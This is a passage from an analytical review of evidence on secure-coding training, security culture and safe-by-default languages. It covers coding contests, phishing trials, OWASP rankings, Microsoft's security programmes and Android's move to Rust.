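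The researchers had to estimate the effect of the courses by comparing teams that had taken them with teams that hadn't. In an earlier paper on the first two contests, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) found that the odds of a security flaw were about 18 times higher for teams from the courses, with a p-value of 0.086. This is very weak evidence, because the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from odds about a third lower to more than 400 times higher. All the teams that hadn't taken the courses were in the cash machine contest, where attackers found a security flaw in nearly every program, so a benefit from training could hardly have shown up. When Parker et al. added the third contest, taking the courses no longer improved the model's predictions enough to be included in it.

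Other researchers have read too much into this result. In a literature review, Mokhberi and Beznosov relied on a related analysis of the same contests to say that some research suggests training is not a significant factor in preventing vulnerabilities. Ryan and colleagues rightly object that a non-significant result doesn't show that training has no effect. But they also treat the 2016 estimate as a possible benefit that narrowly missed statistical significance. As printed, the estimate points the other way, towards more flaws in the programs of people who had taken the courses.

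The courses may have helped with the subjects they covered. In the first two contests, teams from the courses scored 119 points higher on correctness and speed, before any attacks began. This advantage disappeared when the analysis included the third contest, which was about permissions rather than cryptography. Parker et al. suggest that the courses had prepared people for the first two tasks but not the third. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and the score did not measure security.

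The choice of programming language was more clearly associated with security flaws. Parker et al. estimate that the odds of a security flaw were about 11 times higher for programs in C or C++ than for those in languages such as Java and Go, with a confidence interval from 2 to 50. Attackers found a security flaw in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs. Unlike C and C++, Java and Go provide memory safety, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory it should not. Memory safety probably explains much of the gap, because the difference in the first two contests was no longer statistically significant when Ruef and colleagues stopped counting crashes as security flaws.

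Programming language may matter more than training, but the contests were much better suited to detecting an effect of language, since some teams used C or C++ in all three. The teams also chose their own languages, and those that chose C may have differed in other ways. They had good reason to choose it, because their programs ran faster and started with a lead of more than 110 points.

Many teams didn't repair flaws even after an opponent had shown them exactly what was wrong, which is more than any course can give. Repairs covered 23% of the accepted bug reports in the first contest, 38% in the second and 45% in the third. Parker et al. suspect that teams with no chance of winning, and students who already had enough points to pass, saw no reason to continue. In the third contest the organisers also offered prizes to lower-ranked teams, but this did not seem to help.

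### Trials of phishing training

Researchers have run large randomised trials of phishing training, a different kind of security training that teaches people to recognise fraudulent messages meant to trick them into opening a link or giving away a password. The trials studied employees in general rather than programmers, so the results apply to secure coding only by analogy.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided them into five groups and sent everyone a simulated phishing email in each of eight months. Control group members who clicked the link saw an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email that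 had fooled them.

Across ten different emails, an average of just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. In the researchers' statistical model, training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (confidence interval 5% to 14%), so the effect is probably real but small.

The choice of email mattered far more. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer who sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it would record a large improvement even if the course had no effect. Before-and-after studies of secure coding have the same weakness if the second task is easier.

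People left the training page within ten seconds in over half the sessions and completed the training in only 24%. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had seen one but not finished it. Careful people may simply be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished the plain-text version did no better than those who didn't. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, which may have selected more strongly for careful people.

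The medical centre also requires a yearly online course in security. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who last took it more than a year earlier. This is evidence against a benefit that fades within the year, but it can't rule out a lasting benefit because the study had no group that had never taken the course.

Earlier trials were no more encouraging, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller trial they found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well, which suggests that the benefit came from the reminder. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. Laboratory studies have mostly been more positive, perhaps because volunteers read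 the material, spending 15 minutes on it in one study.

Secure coding training could well work better than phishing training. Someone reading email has to spot a new deception within seconds, while a developer who has learned to write parameterised queries can use the same repair every time, and a colleague can check it later. The contrast between volunteers and employees probably carries over, because developers at work have deadlines too. Knowledge also fades. In several studies that Ho and colleagues cite, scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within four to five months.

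### The OWASP Top 10

A published list is a much cheaper way to spread knowledge than a course. The OWASP Top 10, the longest-running awareness list in software security, names the most serious risks in web applications and has had eight editions since January 2003. In *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) hoped the first edition would have a major impact on how people think about web security. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) calls the list an "awareness document", and OWASP (2013) again gave raising awareness as the goal.

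Many developers have still not heard of OWASP's guidance. In the 2020 survey by Gasiba and colleagues, only 40% of those working in Java or Python knew of it, 17 years after its first edition.

Injection flaws, which include SQL injection, have been on the OWASP Top 10 since its first edition. *UOTD* (Frank, 2003), a mailing-list post, reproduces that edition. *A6 2004 Injection Flaws* (OWASP, 2004) covers the second, and *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks* (Prince, 2013) reports on the 2013 edition. *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a post by Semgrep, which makes code scanners, gives injection's later rankings.

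| Edition | Place of injection flaws |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 6th (as "command injection") |
| 2004 | 6th |
| 2013 | 1st |
| 2017 | 1st |
| 2021 | 3rd (now including cross-site scripting) |
| 2025 | 5th |

NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) explains that cross-site scripting was a separate category for most of the list's history, and that OWASP merged it into injection in 2021. The positions before and after that year therefore describe different sets of flaws, so they don't show that the list failed for a decade or that it then began to work.

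The fall from third to fifth in 2025 doesn't show that injection became rarer either. According to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), injection kept its position relative to the categories that had been next to it, and two other categories moved above them all. One of these was software supply chain failures, meaning problems that enter a product through other people's code and tools. It had the fewest occurrences in OWASP's data and ranked where it did largely because security practitioners voted for it in a survey. So injection lost one of those two places partly because practitioners had become more worried about supply chains. In the same year, MITRE ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, and OWASP counts both as injection.

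OWASP's underlying data can't show whether its list reduces vulnerabilities. The organisation asks testing companies what share of applications had at least one flaw of a given type, and deliberately ignores how many each application had. If developers repaired 3,999 of the 4,000 injection flaws in a single application, the figure would stay the same. The testing has also changed. The data covered about 30 types of weakness in 2017 and 589 in 2025. Even if injection flaws have become rarer, the cause might be safer database libraries rather than the list.

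### The best case for training

Training looks most promising as a complement to other measures. In the password experiments, many more developers tried to store passwords securely when asked to, but some of them chose MD5 or Base64. A developer who has learned about bcrypt can respond to the same request with a secure solution. If training works mainly this way, a study of training alone would underestimate its effect, because developers might not use what they learned until somebody asked for security.

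Training may also lead people to better tools. Ryan and colleagues cite a study by Witschey and colleagues that found a correlation between secure-coding training and the adoption of security tools, though this could be because companies that buy a tool also train people to use it. Some knowledge is still necessary. The programs that survived attack best in Build It, Break It, Fix It relied heavily on cryptographic libraries with few settings to get wrong, and developers have to know that such libraries exist and why using one is better than writing their own. One team wrote its own version of RC4, an old cipher, and an attacker was able to change the amount of a withdrawal without breaking the encryption.

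Knowledge probably matters most where no tool can make the decision. A database library can keep commands and data apart, but it can't determine which employees should see a patient's file. Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't, is first on OWASP's 2025 list. In the third contest, which was about this kind of problem, only one team used a library to handle permissions, and the others mostly wrote their own checks. Many forgot that permissions can pass from one user to another, so a person kept access even after whoever had granted it lost theirs. The most successful teams put all their checks in a single function instead of repeating them for every command. A course could teach that in an afternoon, but Parker et al. did not test whether people who had learned it would do it.

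## Can a company change its security culture?

Developers who know how to check permissions properly still need time to do it, and someone else usually decides how they spend their time. Security culture is the set of shared habits, priorities and routines that determine how much attention an organisation gives to security. Companies have tried to change their security culture by bringing in outside experts, running workshops and placing specialists inside teams. Microsoft once paused work on Windows to change its own.

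### A team that learned a lot and changed little

*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) followed a software group whose employer had brought in security consultants. The consultants tested the product, reported its vulnerabilities and trained the group's members. The members understood security better afterward and dealt with the reported flaws, but they kept developing new features as before. They agreed that something needed to change but defended the structure that prevented it.

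*Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016) gives more detail on what is probably the same case, although later reviews count it separately. The group had 37 members in seven teams on three continents and developed a web dashboard for business data. The consultants spent two months on a penetration test, attacking the product as an outsider would and searching its code for weaknesses. They reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical, and then taught a three-day workshop to 23 members. Developers fixed about 77% of the flaws in the next two months.

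Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 members. Many said they were more aware of security, and some described the workshop as an eye-opener, but they couldn't point to any specific change in how they worked. One of the seven teams had added a few reminders to a checklist, such as one to consider whether a feature might have introduced new vulnerabilities. The researchers found nothing else about security in the online notebook where the group planned its work.

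The main reason was that product managers set the priorities. The group used Scrum, in which small teams decide how to do the work but take it from a list that a product manager has put in order. The product managers ranked features by expected business value. They thought customers wouldn't see security, so they didn't list it as a feature and left it to the developers as a matter of quality. The developers got no extra time for it and expected no credit. "If we did not do it, nobody would notice," one said. Another wanted someone higher up to make security a requirement.

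The 56 reported flaws got into the schedule because the consultants entered them in the system that the developers already used for defects. Managers watched the number of open defects and wanted it to fall. So the group could fix known flaws quickly without doing anything to prevent new ones.

One of the two British companies studied in *Security Responses in Software Development* (Lopez, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) worked in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for the product manager's list and two for fixes and testing. Suppose the list includes a button that lets customers export their records. If a tester finds that the button also exports other customers' records, the team fixes it in the last two weeks. But during the first six weeks, the team would have to discuss who should be able to export what, and that discussion competes with the next feature.

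Nobody tested the code written after the workshop by the developers Türpe and colleagues studied, so the developers may have become more careful in ways they didn't mention. The study also had no comparison group. The workshop itself may have contributed to the disappointing result, because the consultant explained attacks well but rarely joined in when developers discussed how to solve the problems. Weir, Becker and colleagues, who later designed their own workshops, see this as the main reason. Türpe and colleagues put more weight on how the company set priorities, and the interviews support that view, since the developers complained about time and recognition.

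Making security a formal priority doesn't necessarily change a team's attitudes either. In *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025), a case study of automated security testing, a team prioritized the testing on its planning board, but many members still considered security secondary to delivering software quickly.

### Workshops aimed at the people who set priorities

In *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, Weir, Becker and colleagues first asked 15 security specialists what had worked for them. The specialists emphasised motivating developers and, to the researchers' surprise, negotiating with product managers. The researchers then designed about six hours of workshops, spread over three months. Participants played a game in which they chose security improvements and learned which attacks these would have stopped. They then listed who might attack their own product and how,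 and met in later months to discuss progress. The researcher who led the sessions was not a security expert.

Three organisations took part. At one, a British company with about 50 employees, the developers realised that their customers competed with each other and might try to see each other's data, so they began checking permissions more carefully. They also added a tool that checks the outside code in their product for known vulnerabilities, and started reviewing the product against one item of the OWASP Top 10 at a time.

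A year later the team still used the tool routinely, although they had never managed to clear all its warnings. They had stopped the OWASP reviews because the schedule left no time for the resulting repairs. They had also dropped an experiment in which one developer secretly inserted flaws to test the reviewers. It ended in embarrassment when colleagues accused someone of sabotage over a genuine mistake.

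The second organisation was a tiny non-profit that trains young people in software work. After a year it was still discussing possible attacks at the start of projects and including security in its code reviews. The third, a team at a large multinational, showed no identifiable change in its product or process, apparently because its practices were already good. A year later, only one of the people interviewed at the company still worked there, and the researchers got no reply to their requests.

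The evidence after a year is what two team leaders told the people who had run the workshops, and Weir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the code became more secure. That doesn't prove, as they say it does, that cheap workshops can bring lasting improvements in security. The British company's customers had also begun asking tough questions about security with every sale, which might have sustained the new habits without any workshop. Still, these teams did change parts of their routine, which the group that Türpe and colleagues studied had not. The habit that lapsed at the British company did so because nobody had set aside time for the work, which had also stopped the larger group.

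*Incorporating Software Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) describes a later attempt to tackle that obstacle directly, with 88 developers in eight organisations. Each organisation ran its own three workshops, which took about five hours in total, after the person leading them had received one or two hours of training. In the last workshop, developers looked for ways to present each security improvement as a benefit to the business, because product managers find it hard to weigh a new feature against the chance that something bad will happen.

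A web development company whose clients resisted paying for security began offering gold, silver and bronze packages, with ten questions to determine which one a client needed. At a surveying company, developers listed improvements and made them when new clients wanted them. By the researchers' ratings, product managers became notably more involved in security decisions in four of the eight organisations and somewhat more involved in two.

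The ratings came from interviews before the workshops and about three months after the start. Two researchers read the transcripts and scored each activity from 0, if nobody mentioned it, to 4, if the team used it in every new project. The average score for involving product managers rose by 2.1 points, and the score for discussing possible attacks by 1.6. Groups led by their line managers gained 3 points on both, while the two groups led by developers gained half a point. This fits the idea that authority over the schedule matters, but with two to four groups in each category, the difference could easily be chance. To the researchers' surprise, having a product manager in the workshops made almost no difference to the score for involving product managers, but groups that had one gained more on discussing possible attacks, 2.3 points compared with 1.

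This method probably exaggerates the improvement. To avoid leading the interviewees, the interviewers didn't ask directly about the activities they were scoring. But developers who have just spent a day discussing possible attacks are more likely to bring the subject up, so their score can rise from 0 even if their practice hasn't changed. The scoring was also difficult. Weir, Becker and Blair (2021), in *A Passion for Security*, used the trial to assess twelve aspects of security maturity, meaning how well a team can judge and meet its security needs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two scorers' agreement across the twelve was 0.18 at first and 0.46 after they had discussed their differences and rescored everything. For the two activities in the later paper, agreement was 0.80.

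The researchers say they have no evidence that the products became more secure. It seems likely that some did, since a few of the changes were specific repairs. But a client who doesn't understand the risks may well choose the bronze package, which would give the developers a business reason to do less security work.

### What large companies adopt, and security champions

The largest body of data on corporate practice comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which has tracked companies' security activities, such as running penetration tests and training developers, since 2008. Assessors collect the data in long interviews, according to Black Duck (2026), the security firm that publishes BSIMM.

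*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analysed the use of 121 security activities at companies with 675,000 developers in total. Use of the activities showed little consistent growth until 2015, then increased strongly. Companies tended to adopt ways of detecting and responding to vulnerabilities slightly before ways of preventing them, which resembles what happened on a small scale in Türpe and colleagues' group. Companies adopted twelve of the activities early, together and more often than any others. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, a related article by Weir, Migues and Williams covering 211 companies over 12 years, found that more than 61% of the companies used each of the top eleven activities.

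These figures show what is normal, but not what works. An activity may be common because it costs little or because auditors ask for it. Companies that have their security assessed are also likely to care about it more than most, and different companies take part in different years. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 companies, and some of the largest increases it reports are in activities that regulators encourage. According to IT Security Guru (2026), automated checks of infrastructure security rose by more than 50% and processes for handling vulnerability reports by more than 40%. If regulation caused those increases, they are evidence of the effect of mandates rather than of cultural change from within.

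One popular idea is to give every team a security champion, a developer who takes a special interest in security. *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, describes champions who answer colleagues' questions, review code for vulnerabilities and keep in touch with the central security team. At one firm their initial training takes only a few days. A champion would fill a gap in the group Türpe and colleagues studied, where nobody could name a person responsible for security and one member answered, "All of us [are responsible], or not?"

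Weir, Migues and Williams argue that their data support placing security champions in development teams. But BSIMM records activities, not flaws, so it can show at most that companies with champions do more security work. A company that can spare developers for the role probably takes security seriously in other ways too. None of these studies compares the vulnerabilities shipped by teams with and without a champion. A company introducing champions gradually could make that comparison by choosing at random which teams get one first. A champion without authority might not have changed much in the group Türpe and colleagues studied, because the product managers would still have decided which work came first.

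### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft's leaders did have that authority. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, infected many computers running Microsoft software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, its chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features, and said that products should be secure when customers first received them.

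A memo like that is an awareness campaign with an unusually powerful sender, but Microsoft also acted on it. In February the company stopped developing new features for Windows, and for the next two months about 8,500 people took security training, analysed possible attacks and searched the code for flaws, without having to fit this work around feature development.

Microsoft ran similar drives on other products and then turned the work into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. In 2004 the company made it mandatory for most products that connect to the internet, handle personal data or are used in businesses. The process combined all four kinds of intervention.

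| Part of the lifecycle | What it required | Kind of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers take a security course every year | Awareness and education |
| Threat modelling | Teams list possible attacks while designing a product | Process |
| Banned functions | Developers replace risky functions with safer versions | Safe default backed by a mandate |
| Tools | Compilers add protections, and other programs search the code for flaws | Safe default and process |
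| Final Security Review | Security staff examine the product before release and can hold it back | Mandate |

The ban on unsafe functions shows how the lifecycle's training, rules and tools worked together. `strcpy`, a standard C function, copies text from one part of memory to another without checking that it fits. If an attacker supplies a longer text than the developer expected, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This buffer overflow may let the attacker take control of the program. A course can warn developers about `strcpy`, but the lifecycle required them to use a replacement that takes the size of the destination into account, and a tool could find any remaining uses before release.

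### Did the lifecycle reduce vulnerabilities?

Microsoft published several comparisons of products from before and after the change. Jeff Jones, who worked on the company's security strategy, counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows XP during its first year. Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole lifecycle, had 66 in its first year, 45% fewer. For its SQL Server database, the company reported 34 vulnerabilities in the first three years of the 2000 version and three in the same period of the 2005 version, a fall of 91%.

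These are counts of vulnerabilities in shipped products, so they are far more relevant than interviews. But they depend on how hard people searched, and it isn't clear which way that biases the comparison. Many more researchers were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2002, and Vista was a larger program than XP, which both suggest that the lifecycle achieved more than the figures show. On the other hand, many companies stayed with XP, so attackers and researchers had less reason to study Vista, and XP's first year included the two months when Microsoft's own staff were combing through Windows code.

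The estimated drop in flaws from Windows XP to Vista depends heavily on what share of each version's flaws we assume people found in its first year. If they found 20% of XP's and 40% of Vista's, XP had about 595 flaws and Vista 165, a fall of 72%. If they found 20% of XP's but only 11% of Vista's, the two versions had about the same number.

Reduced searching is a less plausible explanation for the SQL Server result, because search effort would have had to fall by about nine tenths to produce it alone. David Litchfield, an independent researcher who had found many database flaws, wrote in 2006 that good researchers were examining SQL Server 2005 and that its code was more secure than Oracle's. That is one expert's opinion, but he had no obvious reason to flatter Microsoft. The 2005 version also had more optional features switched off by default, which reduced customers' exposure to attack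 but wouldn't by itself remove flaws from the code.

Microsoft's programme as a whole therefore probably reduced vulnerabilities, perhaps substantially. A more precise estimate isn't possible because no comparable company faced the same researchers without the programme.

The counts also can't separate the effects of the programme's training, tools, bans and reviews, which reached the same products at about the same time. The group that Türpe and colleagues studied is a rough guide to what happens when developers get training and a list of flaws without protected time or a release gate, and its routine didn't change. Concluding that training is useless would still go too far, because a ban on `strcpy` is easier to enforce when developers understand the reason for it, and people who know nothing about attacks can't do threat modelling. The memo may also have been necessary even if it changed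 no code directly, since only senior leaders could have stopped work on Windows.

### Twenty years later

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they were legitimate users. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

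The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years before the attack. The company had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped in 2021, after the procedure caused a major outage, and had not yet built a way to replace them automatically. The Board cited Gates's memo and found that the company had drifted away from it. It suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting security ahead of new cloud features until they had made substantial improvements, much as Gates had done with Windows.

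The lifecycle dealt mainly with flaws in product code, whereas the ageing key was a failure in running an online service. Microsoft may therefore have kept writing safer code while neglecting a danger that its procedures from 2004 didn't cover. But a strong security culture should help with new dangers like this one, because people would notice an old key and have the authority to insist on replacing it. The company's priorities had also changed. Its growth now came from cloud services, Gates had left daily management in 2008, and Microsoft broke up the separate Trustworthy Computing group in 2014.

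Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. After the Board's report, it expanded the programme and said it would base part of senior leaders' pay on progress in security. According to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*, every employee now has a security priority that counts in performance reviews, and 99% have completed compulsory training. Including security in reviews addresses the complaint of the developer who thought nobody would notice security work.

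Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the work on its Secure Future Initiative at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The company calls it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes this because Microsoft didn't halt development of its main products this time, as it had for Trustworthy Computing. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. That leaves ten objectives outside these groups if the total is still 28.

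Microsoft chose the objectives and judges its own progress. Meeting them may well make customers safer, but they mostly describe protections the company has put in place, not how many vulnerabilities it ships or how often attackers succeed. Linking security to pay and reviews gives employees a reason to meet the targets their managers set, but those targets may not cover a neglected signing key, which is partly why such a key is dangerous.

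The incentives also depend on leaders, who could change them next year, as they changed their priorities after 2002. Technical changes may be harder to undo. The results in the 2026 report include a Windows 11 setting that by default loads only drivers certified through Microsoft's compatibility programme, and firmware for new Surface business computers written in Rust, a memory-safe programming language. Developers writing that firmware get Rust's protection whether or not security counts in their performance reviews that year.

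## How much do safe defaults reduce vulnerabilities?

Rust prevents certain mistakes because its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that contains them. A safe default like this takes a decision away from the developer. Once a company has chosen a database library that accepts only parameterised queries, its developers don't have to remember to use them.

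Kern (2025), a security engineer at Google, explains in *Safe Coding* why companies shouldn't rely on every developer being careful. Kern calls an operation risky if it is safe only under some condition, for example that a number is within a certain range or that a database command contains no text from a visitor. Whether the condition holds may depend on code that someone else wrote in a distant part of the program, so even careful developers sometimes misjudge it. If developers get 99.9% of these decisions right and a product contains 10,000 of them, it ships with ten flaws.

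Kern's remedy is to put the risky operation inside a small module that makes sure the condition holds, have experts review that module, and forbid the operation everywhere else. Without the ban, developers can leave the safe module unused, as unprompted students in Bonn did with Spring's password function.

### How Rust prevents a buffer overflow

Copying text with `strcpy` is only one way to write past the end of a piece of memory. Suppose a C program reserves eight places for a name and also records whether the user is an administrator:

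```
char name[8];
char is_admin = 0;
name[i] = c;
```

C numbers the eight places in `name` from 0 to 7 but doesn't check that `i` is one of them. If the compiler has put `is_admin` directly after `name`, an attacker who can set `i` to 8 can write into `is_admin` and become an administrator.

In Rust, the same kind of assignment includes a check. In outline, it works like this:

```
if i < length:
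    unsafe { go to item i in memory }
else:
    stop the program
```

A developer who writes `name[i]` never sees these lines, so can't forget to include them. An attacker may still be able to crash the program by supplying a bad position, but can't read or change the neighbouring memory. The check takes a little time, though compilers can often prove that it is unnecessary and leave it out.

Programs also go wrong by using memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may have stored something else there. Before a Rust program runs, the compiler works out how long each piece of memory stays valid and rejects code in which a reference could outlast it.

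Some code has to handle raw memory, for example to communicate with hardware. Rust developers put such operations in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler permits a few things it otherwise forbids. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and reviewers can use the label to see where to look.

### Android's new code

Around 2019, Google's Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages but left most of the existing C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. In September 2024, Google reported that the share had fallen to 24%, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a share below 20% for 2025.

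The share of vulnerabilities that are memory-safety flaws can fall because there are fewer of these flaws or because there are more of other kinds. Suppose Android had 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, 76 of them memory-safety flaws. If the other 24 stayed constant, a share of 24% would mean that memory-safety flaws had dropped to about eight. But if the 76 stayed constant, the share would also reach 24% once the other kinds had risen to about 240. Google says that the number of memory-safety flaws has fallen, apart from a slight rise in 2023, and it projected 36 for 2024. So the falling share reflects a real decline in memory-safety flaws, at least in those that people found.

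Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability densities. Google knew of one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers couldn't have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo surrounds larger blocks of memory with guard pages, which programs aren't allowed to access. The overflow hit a guard page and caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data, which helped Google identify the problem.

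Rust seems to have made development faster too. Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers roll back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. The comparison covers Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages.

However, engineers didn't choose at random which changes to write in Rust. Part of the difference could arise because Rust probably goes into new components more often, while a change to an old C++ component has to fit in with years of other people's code. Teams new to Rust will also probably see smaller gains at first. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise caused a large improvement in Rust's review times between 2023 and 2024.

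### Why the old code could stay

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, so it may seem odd that vulnerabilities fell so far. Google explains this by the age of the code. People gradually find and repair flaws, so old code has fewer left. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, the density of flaws after t years is:

density after t years = original density × e^(−t/λ)

With an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e^(−5/2.5) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 of its original vulnerability density. New code is therefore about 7.4 times as dense in vulnerabilities.

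Suppose a company's developers add 100 memory-safety flaws a year, and people find and fix 100 a year. If the company starts writing all its new code in a safe language, it stops adding these flaws. After five years, people would be finding only about 14 a year, even if nobody had rewritten any old code. Rewriting the old code would mostly have replaced code whose flaws people had already fixed.

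Companies can't switch to safe languages overnight. Google simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and whose new code shifts to safe languages over ten years. By the end, vulnerabilities had fallen sharply, even though the total amount of unsafe code had grown.

Research from outside Google supports the decay. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that vulnerability lifetimes in open-source projects roughly followed this exponential pattern. But average lifetimes varied widely, and the formula is sensitive to them.

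| Code | Average lifetime of a flaw | New code's density compared with five-year-old code's |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser | about 2 years | 12 times |
| Google's simulation | 2.5 years | 7.4 times |
| All projects in the study | about 4 years | 3.5 times |
| OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | about 7 years | 2 times |

A project like OpenSSL would therefore benefit much more slowly from changing only its new code. After five years, about half of its old flaws would remain.

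In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system, and nine years in the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. That fits the idea of decay and is discouraging for anyone who hoped two decades of growing awareness had improved new code.

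Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only if somebody finds it, which is a weakness of the formula. Old code may contain many flaws that people couldn't find with the methods they had. Alexopoulos and colleagues noticed that the flaws people fixed got older each year as the code aged.

AI models that search for vulnerabilities are now testing this. *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a report by the software-monitoring company Datadog, found that the median cloud service had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in its third-party code in February 2026 and 16 in November. Those figures don't separate old code from new. If many of the newly discovered vulnerabilities are in old code, leaving that code alone was riskier than it looked in 2024. But old code will also improve faster if developers fix what the models find.

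### How far to trust the Android figures

The evidence comes from Google, which made the change itself, and the central comparison rests on a single Rust flaw. The small sample is less of a problem than it sounds because the gap is so large. A 95% confidence interval around a count of one runs from almost zero to about 5.6. Even 5.6 flaws in 5 million lines would be a density of 1.1 per million, about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

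A better objection is that the Rust code is young, so people have had less time to search it. By Google's decay formula, only about 45% of the flaws in two-year-old code should still be undiscovered. Researchers may also have searched Rust less thoroughly because they expected to find little. But even if they had found only 1% of the flaws, the true density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

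The `unsafe` blocks amount to about 200,000 lines. They would contain around 200 vulnerabilities if they had as many per line as C and C++ code, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests this is partly because `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks in place, and partly because developers put such code in modules they can check separately and review it more carefully.

The 1,000 figure for C and C++ is harder to assess, because Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google calculated it. It may also reflect older components that do more dangerous work, such as decoding video. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but only several large errors in the same direction would bring the reduction below tenfold.

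Google also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026), an independent researcher, says that Google rejected eight of his reports as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities, and that he later found fixes in the shipped code in exactly those places. This is one dissatisfied researcher's account. Missing reports would distort the trend only if Google had become stricter over time or treated memory-safety flaws differently from others.

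Rust also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw, such as a missing permission check. If the 36 memory-safety flaws projected for 2024 were 24% of the total, Android had about 150 vulnerabilities that year. The November 2026 update alone fixed 216 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). The most severe let attackers run code on a phone without its owner doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because Android's updates usually include chipmakers' components too. Better searching also probably explains much of the increase. But after a change that large, the share of memory-safety flaws in 2025 may be a poor guide to 2026.

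### Cross-site scripting at Google

To prevent cross-site scripting, Google kept its programming languages and changed what their compilers accept. Imagine a search page that repeats the visitor's search term above the results:

```
heading.innerHTML = term;
```

Assigning text to `innerHTML` makes the browser treat it as part of the page, including any code it contains. If a site displays search terms this way, an attacker can hide code in the search term of a link and persuade someone to click the link. The code then runs in that person's browser and can read whatever the site would show them.

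Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe how Google's compilers reject this line. The developer has to use a replacement function that accepts only a special type of value, `SafeHtml`. In simplified form, the permitted version is:

```
setHtml(heading, sanitize(term));
```

Ordinary text doesn't count as `SafeHtml`, and developers can produce a `SafeHtml` value in only a few ways. They can write the text directly into the program, where no visitor can alter it. They can pass it through a sanitiser, which removes anything that might run as code. Or they can use a template that converts special characters so that the browser only displays them. Anyone who needs something else must ask a security expert for an exemption. The compiler only has to check types, which it already does, rather than trace a visitor's text through the whole program, which is extremely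 difficult.

Google prevents SQL injection in the same way. Its database library accepts queries only as a `TrustedSqlString`, which developers can build only from text in the program's own source code. A query with a visitor's name inserted into it won't compile, so the developer has to pass the name separately.

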